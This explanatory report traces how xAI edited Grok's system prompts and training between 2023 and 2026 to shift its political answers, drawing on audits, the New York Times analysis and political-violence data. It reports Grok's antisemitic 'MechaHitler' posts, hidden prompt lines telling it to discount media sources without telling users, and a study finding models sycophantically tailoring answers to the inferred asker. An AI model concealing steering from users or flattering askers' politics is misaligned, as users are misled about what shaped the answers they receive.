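# How xAI tried to change Grok's political stance

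## What Grok is and where its answers come from

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, a company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. Like ChatGPT, it runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next and uses those predictions to write its answers. Grok also answers people publicly on X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk controls. Musk wanted an alternative to chatbots that he considered left-leaning, but he found Grok's answers too "woke" as well, and xAI has repeatedly changed Grok's instructions and training to correct this. Some of the changes barely affected the answers, while others had results that xAI had to publicly retract.

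xAI's launch post, *Announcing Grok* (2023), appeared on November 3 and offered "a very early beta product" to a limited number of users in the United States. Musk planned to open it to X's Premium+ subscribers next, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s AI startup xAI unveils Grok, its first generative AI chatbot* (2023). The post promised wit, "a rebellious streak" and answers to "spicy questions" that most other systems reject. It also stated a political aim, which was to build tools "useful to people of all backgrounds and political views". Taken literally, that aim does not call for a conservative model.

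At that point xAI was formally separate from Musk's other businesses, though Fortune (2023) noted that it would work closely with X and could feed Grok live posts from the network. xAI took over X's parent company on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI on February 2, 2026, according to the prospectus for SpaceX's share sale, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). O'Brien (2026) reported the second deal as a step toward that sale. SpaceX went public in June, and on July 6 xAI renamed itself SpaceXAI (Gizmodo, 2026), though most of the attempts to change Grok's politics happened under the old name. The prospectus put Musk's share of the votes after the offering at about 82.4%, which means that Musk, who complains about Grok's answers, controls both the company that writes its instructions and the network on which it gives many of those answers.

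People meet Grok in three ways, and they are less alike than the shared name suggests.

The most public version of Grok is the @grok bot on X. A user tags it under somebody's post, often with a question like "is this accurate?", and it usually replies in under 450 characters (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, collected 182,707 such threads from March to early October 2025, containing close to 1.1 million posts. Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety were among the most common subjects. Users often asked the bot to settle an argument, and everyone in the dispute could read its answer. One user asked it to choose among three Nigerian presidential candidates on competence and credibility, and it chose Peter Obi. Within a thread, Grok's posts drew 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts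 did.

People can also use Grok in its own app, on the web or a phone, where conversations are private and xAI sells subscriptions such as SuperGrok. SpaceX says that about 550 million people used Grok or X in the month to March 31, 2026, and that about 117 million of them used Grok's features, either in the app or inside X.

The third way is the API, which outside programmers use to send questions to the model and build its answers into their own products. It usually leaves out the instructions that xAI writes for its consumer products. Researchers like it because they can ask hundreds of questions under the same conditions, but their findings may not hold in the app. For example, Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, reported that Grok 4.7 named candidates when asked through the API whom to vote for, while the consumer app declined.

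### Four layers

Four things shape what Grok writes: pretraining, post-training, the system prompt and search. xAI completes pretraining and post-training before anyone types a question, and they set the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that produce its output. The system prompt and search give the model text to read while it answers, without changing the weights.

In **pretraining**, the first stage, the model predicts each next word in a very large collection of text, mostly from the internet, and adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. It learns grammar and facts this way, and also which opinions tend to appear together and how people on each side phrase them. xAI chooses the collection, but people outside the company wrote nearly all of it. By xAI's own account, a training run occupies tens of thousands of specialized chips "for months on end", so nobody repeats one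 just to fix an unwelcome answer. Outsiders cannot inspect the collection. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* names Reddit, whose users lean left, and Wikipedia as the largest sources for language models in general. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek that Grok's training text also includes posts from X, but xAI keeps the proportions secret.

A pretrained model can continue a text in almost any voice, which makes it a poor assistant. **Post-training** gives it a more consistent voice. People, whom xAI calls tutors, write example answers and rate the model's attempts, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. xAI controls post-training by choosing the tutors and giving them guidelines, but the tutors' own judgment presumably has some influence too, which is why Brookings recommends recruiting raters with varied politics.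 A round of post-training aimed at tone or values needs far less computing than pretraining. It can take days or weeks, much of it spent on the examples and ratings, which outsiders do not normally see.

The **system prompt** is a page or so of plain text that xAI writes and the model reads before every conversation. The @grok bot has its own. Changing a prompt takes minutes, costs almost nothing and takes effect from the next conversation. Mahadevan told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people". Outsiders can see this layer best, because in May 2025 xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The published text may be incomplete, however. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reported that researchers had found extra instructions, invisible to the user, in some of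 their requests to Grok.

With **search**, xAI decides whether and where the model may look things up, but the text it reads comes from whoever wrote the web page or post. SpaceX puts the stream from X at about 350 million posts a day, so the available text can change within the hour without any action by xAI. Outsiders can often see which pages an answer cites, but not why the search returned those pages rather than others. In the study that Begeek covered, Grok refused to pick an election candidate in 27 of 30 cases once the researchers cut off its web access. That is a small sample, and a refusal doesn't show which side Grok would have taken, but search evidently had a lot to do with whether it took a side at all.

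### One question through all four

Suppose that someone tags @grok under a post about a wage bill and asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage. (The example is invented, but people ask the bot this kind of thing all day.)

In pretraining, the model learns from text about minimum wages that includes economists' estimates of job losses, union pamphlets, encyclopedia entries and many forum arguments. If more of that text was written in favor of a raise than against one, the most likely continuation of "the evidence suggests" will lean toward a raise, even if no one at xAI intended it. Post-training then adjusts the model's answers. Tutors may have given high marks to answers that set out both sides without reaching a conclusion, or their guidelines may have treated one side's standard argument as a cliché to avoid. In either case, the model learns a habit that it also applies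 to wage questions no tutor saw.

The system prompt also affects the answer. Even an instruction to be brief matters, since 450 characters leave room for one study but not three. An instruction to distrust official statistics would matter more, because much of the research on wages depends on them. Finally, the model may search X, where the posts it finds come from people who felt strongly enough about the bill to write something that afternoon. If a restaurant owner's complaint has gone viral, it could end up in the answer as evidence.

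If Grok's two or three sentences lean to one side, the user can't tell from them which of the four layers caused the slant. Finding out requires changing one thing at a time, such as by asking through the API without the consumer prompt, switching search off, or putting the same question to an older version. Any slant that remains through all of these tests probably comes from the weights. Telling pretraining from post-training is harder, since it requires a copy of the model from before the tutors' work began.

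The system prompt is the quickest layer to edit, so it is a tempting place to start when correcting a slant, whether or not the prompt caused it.

### What "political lean" means, and one measurement

A model's political lean is a consistent tendency of its answers to sit closer to one political side on a stated test. In late 2025, Brookings gave Grok two well-known quizzes, with the same wording around the questions. On the Political Compass Test, Grok had moved clearly to the right compared with earlier testing, but the Pew Research Center's typology quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". A claim that Grok is right-wing or left-wing is therefore incomplete unless it names the test.

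*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) measured the political leanings of six language models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. It did not test Grok. In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans. For each question, they calculated whether the model's answer was closer to those of Democratic-leaning or Republican-leaning respondents surveyed from 2017 to 2021.

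The measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance, which sounds worse than it is. When a model gives a single answer on a scale with evenly spaced options, the distance is just the average number of steps between that answer and the answers people gave, divided by the largest number of steps possible. With *k* options, the model on option *m*, and a share *p*(*i*) of the group on option *i*:

distance = [ *p*(1)·|1 − *m*| + … + *p*(*k*)·|*k* − *m*| ] / (*k* − 1)

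For example, a model might answer "somewhat favor" on a four-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". If a hypothetical 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of Democrats choose the four options in order, they are on average 0.75 steps from the model's answer. Dividing by the scale's three steps gives a distance of 0.25. If the hypothetical shares for Republicans are 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, they are on average 1.2 steps away, a distance of 0.40. The model's answer to this question therefore counts as closer to Democrats.

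The six models were closer to Democrats on 57 to 63% of the 1,540 questions. This is a modest tilt, since a model with no lean should land near half. But the parties hardly differ on many of the questions, so being closer to one party means little there. On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, the share rose to between 75 and 82%. All six models also scored left of center on the two quizzes that Brookings had used.

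Törnberg and Schimmel then added one sentence before the question, in which the asker identified as a conservative Republican. On the 500 most partisan questions, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the asker identified as a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93%. On a smaller set of questions, they also asked the models which answer the asker would like to hear. With no identity given, the models picked the option that Democrats favor in 75% of cases. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that part of the measured lean comes from the models tailoring their answers to the asker, because they treat a person with a questionnaire as a left-leaning academic.

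One could object that "as a conservative Republican" is a mild instruction to answer like one. The researchers reply that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right, whereas a model committed to left-wing views should resist. This argument seems weaker than they suggest, because a model that starts further left also has more room to move right. The result when the prompt gives no identity is better evidence for their reading, and they acknowledge that the models are probably following instructions to some extent.

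The tests used no system prompt, so the lean must come from training and from how the questions were asked. If xAI pretrained Grok on much the same internet text, Grok may well have started with a similar lean to these six models, but the study didn't test Grok and so can't confirm this.

### Main events, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 3, 2023 | xAI announces Grok | xAI |
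| February 2025 | Users find an instruction to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation | Czopek |
| March 28, 2025 | xAI takes over X's parent company | SpaceX |
| May 14, 2025 | The @grok bot brings up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated replies | Czopek |
| May 15, 2025 | xAI blames an "unauthorized modification" and promises to publish its system prompts | Czopek |
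| June 21, 2025 | Musk asks X users for "politically incorrect" facts to use in training | Czopek |
| July 4 weekend, 2025 | xAI adds an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims | Czopek |
| July 8, 2025 | The @grok bot posts antisemitic remarks and calls itself "MechaHitler" | Czopek |
| July 9, 2025 | xAI releases Grok 4 | Czopek |
| February 2, 2026 | SpaceX takes over xAI | SpaceX |
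| April 2026 | xAI releases Grok 4.3 | SpaceX |
| June 2026 | SpaceX goes public | Gizmodo |
| July 6, 2026 | xAI renames itself SpaceXAI | Gizmodo |
| October 2026 | The research studio Convovo reports that Grok 4.7, made to choose, recommends Republicans in 92% of its answers | Сизов |

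## What Musk meant by "woke" and what he wanted instead

The word "woke" once meant alert to racial injustice. Critics now apply it to progressive views on race, gender and inequality that they find dogmatic. In December 2022, when a Twitter user asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to turn off GPT's "woke settings", Musk warned against training AI "to be woke – in other words, lie", Fortune reported. Equating a political position with falsehood makes his later complaints about Grok hard to act on, because an engineer trying to remove false statements would change different answers from one trying to remove left-wing statements.

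### The complaints, 2023 to 2025

In April 2023, Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI's programmers were "training the AI to lie" or to keep quiet on sensitive subjects. He promised "a maximum truth-seeking AI" that might offend people. Grok reached X's paying subscribers on December 8. Oremus reported in the Washington Post article *Elon Musk promised an anti-‘woke’ chatbot. It’s not going as planned* that Grok most offended people who had expected it to take their side. It answered "yes" when a user asked whether trans women are real women. It told an anti-vaccine influencer that vaccines do not cause autism, and it endorsed diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs, which Musk calls propaganda. The Post got the same answers when it asked Grok these questions.

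David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, tested Grok that month with a quiz of more than 60 questions. The quiz scores people on economics, from left to right, and on social policy, from authoritarian to libertarian. Business Insider India reported that Grok came out left-leaning and libertarian, close to ChatGPT and apparently a little further left. Musk replied that the chart "exaggerates the situation" but that xAI was "taking immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral". Rozado agreed that Grok had scored less far to the left on some of his other tests.

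*Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* (Willison, 2023) recounts how Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to a similar multiple-choice test in an earlier paper on ChatGPT. They found that models were far more likely to give unbiased answers to open-ended questions. Rozado's chart is therefore decent evidence that Grok resembled ChatGPT, since it used the same quiz for both, but weaker evidence of how left-wing either would sound in conversation.

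Two weeks after the launch, the psychologist and YouTube personality Jordan Peterson wrote that Grok was "near as woke" as ChatGPT. Musk blamed the training text: "Unfortunately, the Internet (on which it is trained), is overrun with woke nonsense." He added that Grok would improve, since this was only the beta.

In February 2025, Musk announced that the new Grok 3 was "so based", internet slang for unconcerned with political correctness. As proof, he posted an answer in which Grok called the technology news site The Information "garbage" and recommended X instead. When an Axios reporter asked about the same site, Grok gave a much kinder review. After a day of testing, Axios found the chatbot "more mainstream than not" (*Musk's "based" Grok 3 takes the middle of the road*, 2025).

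The dispute over political violence began on June 17, 2025. Three days earlier, a gunman had killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband, and within hours Musk had written that "the far left is murderously violent". The accused man had a list of at least 45 targets, all Democrats. Gizmodo's *Elon Says He’s Working to ‘Fix’ Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* (2025) reports that a user asked @grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been "more frequent and deadly", that left-wing violence was rising but more often hit property, and that definitions vary. "Major fail, as this is objectively false," Musk wrote. "Grok is parroting legacy media." He meant established newspapers and broadcasters, and he added that he was working on it. When another user asked whether Grok agreed with Musk, it mostly disagreed,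 citing 267 right-wing incidents with 91 deaths and 66 left-wing incidents with 19 deaths.

In July, Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk apologized for "this idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. According to Brookings, the version he released the next day named "sub-replacement fertility rates", meaning too few births to sustain the population.

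A few days later, after the "MechaHitler" posts, Musk returned to the subject of Grok's training text. On July 12 he wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning from pretraining. On July 13 he described a "vast mountain of left-wing bullshit" online and a much smaller right-wing one, with little in between. He explained the imbalance by saying, "The right doesn't write very much!" Maginative (2025) collected the posts.

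### Five aims

These complaints conflate at least five aims for a chatbot: being accurate, balancing the sides, refusing to take sides, leaning right, and agreeing with its owner.

Musk usually talks about accuracy, using phrases like "truth-seeking" and "objectively false". xAI's launch promise to serve people of all political views sounds more like balance, where the model presents each side's case fairly. "Politically neutral" could mean balance or refusing to take sides. Refusing doesn't fit well with Musk's other statements, though, because he attacked OpenAI for keeping its model quiet, and xAI advertised that Grok would answer questions other chatbots reject.

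Musk did not say in any of these exchanges that he wanted a right-leaning model. One xAI worker nevertheless told Business Insider that "we're training the Maga version of ChatGPT", a remark that Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee quoted in a June 2025 piece republished by TechCentral. The fertility episode looks most like Musk wanting Grok to agree with him. Data can't settle what threatens Western civilization most, so he could hardly have been correcting an error when he replaced an answer he disliked with one he preferred.

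xAI's own definition of "woke" didn't help much either. In an internal training document, xAI told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and defined wokeness as being "aware of and actively attentive to important societal facts and issues", according to *Inside Grok's war on woke*, BusinessGhana's copy of a Business Insider report. A tutor who took this definition literally would mark answers down for paying attention to important societal facts.

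### Political violence as a test case

The question from June 2025 is useful here because researchers have counted the attacks, so it is possible to check who was right.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compiled 750 terrorist attacks and plots in the United States from 1994 to July 4, 2025. It counted premeditated violence by nonstate actors who sought political goals through broad psychological impact. CSIS's *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025) attributes 112 deaths over the past decade to right-wing attackers and 13 to left-wing attackers. The same data contain 152 right-wing and 41 left-wing attacks and plots since 2016, according to Axios' *Study* (2025). Grok's June figures for incidents were higher on both sides, but the ratio was similar, at roughly four to one.

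The libertarian Cato Institute counted only killings, from 1975 to 2025. Four researchers independently classified the killers' ideologies and agreed 95.7% of the time. They attributed 363 deaths to the right and 68 to the left, a ratio of 5.3 to 1. The 1995 Oklahoma City bombing accounts for 168 of the deaths attributed to the right, and without it the ratio falls to 2.9 to 1. Since 2008 the ratio has been 3.5 to 1. Cato also cites a 2024 report from the Justice Department's research agency that counted 520 right-wing and 78 left-wing killings since 1990. These counts all attribute more killings to the right, though the size of the gap depends on the definitions used.

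Musk's side has better arguments than blaming "legacy media", including one about what the researchers leave out. *The Left-Wing Terrorism That Doesn't Count* (2025), from the conservative site Hot Air, argues that CSIS's result depends on how it defines terrorism. For example, a definition that requires premeditation would exclude much of the rioting of 2020. Cato replies that the 19 most prominent homicides in those riots were mainly shootings of looters by police or property owners, or ordinary crimes. That is a good answer about deaths, but someone who also counts burned shops as violence would still attribute a larger share of that year's violence to the left.

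The recent trend also helps Musk's case. In the first half of 2025, CSIS recorded five left-wing incidents and one right-wing incident, the first left-wing lead in more than 30 years. Critics said these were far too few incidents to support a trend. Just Security's *Correctly Assessing Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025) adds that CSIS seems to have omitted plausible right-wing cases, including that of a teenager active in neo-Nazi communities who allegedly killed his mother and stepfather as part of a plot to assassinate Trump. For all of 2025, CSIS attributed 10 of 20 attacks and plots against the government to the extreme left, more than to the right, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Outside the Beltway's *American Political Violence Highest in Decades*. The left therefore still led in that category over the full year, but one year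 cannot reverse the total since 2016.

Vice President J. D. Vance has instead cited opinion polls, calling it "a statistical fact" that political violence is a bigger problem on the left. Cato cites the political scientist Ryan Kennedy, who asked people what they meant when they told pollsters they supported political violence. Many were thinking of court orders or resistance to a dictator.

The data on attacks and deaths since 2016 support Grok's June 2025 conclusion, which Musk wrongly disputed. Grok's answer did have a flaw, because it listed the January 6 Capitol riot among events that caused "significant fatalities". Cato doesn't count the best-known death that day, that of the rioter Ashli Babbitt, because a police officer shot her.

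Each aim would produce a different answer to the same question today:

| Aim | A good answer under that aim |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The right, by attacks and by deaths, though left-wing attacks have risen from a low level and led in early 2025 |
| Balance | The death counts that the left cites, and the riots and recent attacks that the right cites, with the weaknesses of each and no verdict |
| Refusal to take sides | A pointer to the main datasets, without a ranking |
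| A right-leaning position | The recent rise in left-wing attacks first, including the 2025 assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and the longer record briefly at the end |
| Agreement with Musk | The left |

The right-leaning answer can lean through its choice and order of facts, even if every sentence in it is true. Refusing to answer isn't always evasive, either. The dataset behind ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) records specific motives, such as white supremacy or militant anarchism, instead of sorting incidents into left and right. As xAI changed the prompts between May and July 2025, Grok went from declining to answer, to blaming the right, to blaming the left, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

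### The argument from biased training text

Musk's posts also contain an argument for why a correction to the right would improve accuracy. He never set it out in order, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Text on the internet leans left.
2. A model trained on that text inherits the lean.
3. The views it inherits are false.
4. So moving the model to the right makes it more truthful.

The online text that language models learn from probably does lean left, because it relies on Reddit and Wikipedia. Peterson complained that the "woke mob" had saturated academic writing as well. Musk's two mountains are an impression, however, and he offered no count. A count would also need a rule for what is left-wing. In Lee's example, a model trained on all the credible climate research will probably call the problem urgent and suggest remedies that resemble the Green New Deal, a Democratic climate program.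 Those papers could be counted as left-wing text, although they mostly report measurements.

Rozado told the Post that Grok and ChatGPT had probably learned from similar internet text, so their similar answers didn't surprise him. This supports Musk on Grok but undercuts what he had said about OpenAI. If both models lean left because they learned from similar text, ChatGPT's lean doesn't require dishonesty by its programmers. The Decoder reported that Peterson also distrusted OpenAI, but trusted Musk not to add "an overlay of virtue-signaling philosophical idiocy".

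In later work, Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 models, including Grok, and most of the assistants scored left of center. According to The Decoder, the lean appeared in models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses example answers. He did not find it in models that had only been pretrained, but their answers were too incoherent to be conclusive. If the lean arises largely in post-training, xAI has more control over it than Musk's complaints about the internet imply.

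Some left-leaning output from AI models has certainly been false. The White House's examples include a model that drew Founding Fathers and Vikings with the wrong race or sex, and another that said a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. But the historical images came from a change Google made to its Gemini model, not from views the model had inherited. Lee explains that Google had adjusted Gemini so that a request for a lawyer would not always produce a white man. The images show that a developer's correction can go wrong, so they are a poor argument for another correction.

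Lee disagrees with Musk and argues that such answers sound "woke" because the truth does. He is right about vaccines, but he also lists the benefits of DEI programs as an established fact, which is much more contested. Some of the answers that annoyed Grok's users in 2023 were about factual questions with clear answers, such as whether vaccines cause autism. Others were about questions like whether trans women are women, which depends largely on values and on what the speaker means by "woman", so a dataset can't show either answer to be false. The phrase "woke nonsense" covers both kinds of answer, but only answers to factual questions could make Grok inaccurate.

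Moving Grok to the right might make it more truthful if its errors all leaned left by the same amount. But Grok was correct about vaccines and political violence, so a general push to the right would damage those answers while it repaired others. Musk's own description also counts against such a push, since he called the smaller, right-wing mountain bullshit too. If both are bad, the remedy is better text, and he did plan to retrain Grok on selected data. Lee doubted that this could work for a "non-woke" bot, which he thought would have to draw on less knowledge.

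### Neutrality in the executive order

On July 23, 2025, two weeks after the "MechaHitler" posts, President Trump signed an order on the same complaint, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It covers only models that federal agencies buy, which vendors must develop under two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

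The rule for developers covers only what a company does on purpose, so it does not seem to forbid a political lean that came from the internet without anyone intending it, as Musk says Grok's did. A deliberate push to the right would break the rule unless the company disclosed it, and so would a hidden instruction to agree with the owner. Disclosure is fairly easy, because the order tells officials to let vendors comply by revealing a system prompt or similar documents, and xAI has promised to publish its prompts anyway.

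The order's idea of dogma is less even-handed, since it names only DEI and no conservative counterpart. Its definition of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A Brookings commentary asks what freedom from such dogmas would mean in practice, since it surely can't require algorithms that favor discrimination. Stanford researchers doubt that any model can be fully neutral, because even a moderate position is a political one. They suggest approximations such as declining to answer, presenting all reasonable views or labeling biased answers, but a company would still have to choose among them.

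The order remains in force, and agencies have spent 2026 turning it into contract terms. The White House budget office (OMB) issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on December 11, 2025, three weeks late. It gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to write the principles into their purchasing rules and to let employees report answers that violate them. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, the guidance bans no particular model and mainly requires vendors to explain how they build, train and modify their models. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors may evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little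 scrutiny.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's buying, then drafted a standard AI clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles". GSA adopted some of the public's suggestions and issued the clause ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on October 19, the date given in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). That month the Pentagon sent its acquisition leaders guidance on both principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*), although the budget office had exempted the Pentagon's national security systems.

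## General instructions in the system prompt and how far they moved the answers

Between May and July 2025, xAI repeatedly edited the system prompt of the @grok bot. Most of the political lines in these edits gave the model a general attitude to apply to every question, such as distrust of the media, and named no party or policy. With this approach, a company doesn't have to list the answers it dislikes, but the results are hard to predict because nobody has decided in advance what distrust of the media implies about abortion or the minimum wage.

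### The edits

The first published version of the system prompt dates from May 16, the day after xAI promised to release its prompts. The Verge's *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* (2025) reports that this version described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and told it not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". It also told Grok to hold only to its "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality". As written, these instructions favor neither side, since a left-wing reader could apply them to a conservative newspaper.

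xAI made the next edit on July 6, less than three weeks after Musk complained about Grok's answer on political violence. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* (2025) quoted the new lines. For questions about current events, subjective claims or statistics, xAI told the bot to look for diverse sources and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", with "no need to repeat this to the user". xAI also told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, provided that they were "well substantiated".

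In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, called the July wording more aggressive than the earlier wording. In May, xAI had left the model to judge each report, but in July it judged "subjective viewpoints" in advance and left the model to decide only which viewpoints were subjective. A user whose answer left out a newspaper's analysis could not tell that the bot had discounted it.

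On July 8, the day of the antisemitic posts, xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) reproduce several of the edits, but they date the removal to July 9 and the next edit to July 12 instead of July 11. Time zones probably explain the difference, since an evening in California is already the next day in Germany, where they work.

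In the July 11 edit, xAI asked the bot to be more independent and not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media, The Decoder reported. According to The Decoder, the "politically incorrect" permission returned on July 15, when xAI restored an earlier prompt. But the edit that Neumann and colleagues date to July 12 already includes a reworded version: "Your response can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated." The bot therefore seems to have lacked the permission for only about three days.

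On July 15, xAI also deleted a passage that described Grok as having a "fantastic sense of dry humor", allowed vulgarity and included the line "you never parrot the crap from context". In the same edit, xAI added a line requiring independent analysis, because Grok had been looking up Musk's opinions.

The app had its own prompt. When Grok 4 was released on July 9, its prompt included both the media line and the "politically incorrect" line, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). xAI had just removed the second line from Grok 3's prompt. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) reproduces a full version of the Grok 4 prompt from that summer, which still contains both lines. The prompt also allows Grok to respond to any "subjective political question forcing a certain format or partisan response" by ignoring those restrictions and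 giving a "non-partisan viewpoint" instead. In a forced-choice test of the app, Grok is therefore allowed to disregard the requirement to pick one of the listed answers.

xAI maintains a public repository for the prompts of both the assistant and the @grok bot. A page titled *Grok 4.1*, in a third-party collection of leaked prompts, shows the two lines surviving into that later model. xAI evidently regarded them as worth keeping, and it blamed the antisemitic posts on older instructions.

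### What the New York Times measured

Individual replies are poor evidence of what an edit did, because screenshots from the week of the July 6 edit could have made Grok look like either a supporter or an opponent of its owner, Elon Musk. The day before the edit, Grok was telling people that cuts by Trump and Musk to the weather services contributed to deaths in the Texas floods. After the edit, one user reported that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

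The New York Times tested Grok's system prompts more systematically in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, an analysis published in September 2025. Its reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago, each time with one of the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. They asked repeatedly, which matters because a model's answers can vary between runs, and examined thousands of answers in all, according to WUSF (2025). Since the questions stayed the same, answers under the May and July prompts should differ mainly because of the prompts.

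The Times found that by July 11, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. FlowingData, a data visualization site, quotes this passage. The Decoder's summary instead describes the social answers as "still" leaning left, which doesn't imply that they moved. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports, like the Times, that Grok became more left-wing on social issues, and adds that the gap between subjects grew.

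At least 21 of the 41 answers moved right and about 14 moved left, so no more than about six stayed where they were. If the number of rightward moves was near that minimum, the net shift was only about seven questions to the right. Someone at xAI who checked only the average might have seen a modest success and missed that the answers on abortion and discrimination had moved left.

According to heise, Grok's answers had become increasingly conservative since May, but the first update after the antisemitic posts moved them clearly to the left. Within days, they moved right again. The timing of these shifts fits the published edits rather well, as xAI first removed the "politically incorrect" line and then restored the permission. This doesn't prove that the line was responsible, since the July 11 edit also contained other new instructions.

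The Times also tested the version of Grok that xAI supplies to businesses, which has no editorial prompt. On the same questions, this version was much more neutral and resembled ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant came from deliberate editorial choices. That seems right as an explanation of the difference between the two versions, and this difference is the best evidence in the analysis that the prompts mattered.

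The underlying model may itself have leaned left. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) relays the Times's observation that studies generally find ChatGPT and Gemini leaning left, and a model that resembles them presumably does too. Some of the rightward movement may therefore have brought Grok closer to the center. Counting the answers that moved right can't settle this, because the count shows only the direction of each move, not where the answer ended up.

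### Two questions across the dates

One of the Times's examples was the question from Musk's June dispute, whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" when given the May 16 prompt, but with the July 6 prompt it said that "the left has been associated with more violent incidents".

Both answers seem to closely follow the instructions in their prompts. In May, xAI had asked for extreme skepticism and neutrality, and the model's answer was that no statistics were neutral enough, although several research groups count these attacks. In July, xAI asked it to presume media bias and to be willing to say politically incorrect things. The July answer blamed the left, which fit both instructions because news reports mostly attributed more of the violence to the right.

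It was also false, as the CSIS data on attacks and plots since 2016 show. The requirement that claims be "well substantiated" should have caught this, but the model had to judge what counted as substantiation just after reading an instruction to discount many of the sources that report the evidence. A safeguard like this depends on the model's judgment on the particular question, which the rest of the prompt had interfered with.

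The other example is the question of how many genders there are. On July 8, Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders. With the July 11 prompt, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said that, scientifically, there are two.

Much of this disagreement is about what "gender" means. If it means biological sex, two is a common short answer, though it leaves out intersex conditions. If it means how people identify, there is no fixed number. Grok could have explained this in a sentence under either prompt. Instead, three days of editing replaced one flat answer with its opposite.

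The word "fluff" suggests that the instructions on tone also affected the answer. Telling a model that it never parrots "the crap from context" could make it sound dismissive of views it disagrees with. The July 11 answer ridicules the earlier view as well as rejecting it, which makes the shift look larger than a change of position alone would.

This answer on gender moved right, while most of the movement on social issues was to the left. The starting points may explain the difference. According to heise, Grok had swung left around the time of the July 8 answer, so a return from there would count as a move to the right even if Grok ended up no further right than it had been in May.

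### Why one vague sentence reaches so many answers

The system prompt precedes every conversation, so any line in it can affect every answer. Neumann and colleagues explain that system prompts also take precedence over what users write. A user who asks a bland question about taxes does nothing to counteract an attitude that xAI has already put in the prompt.

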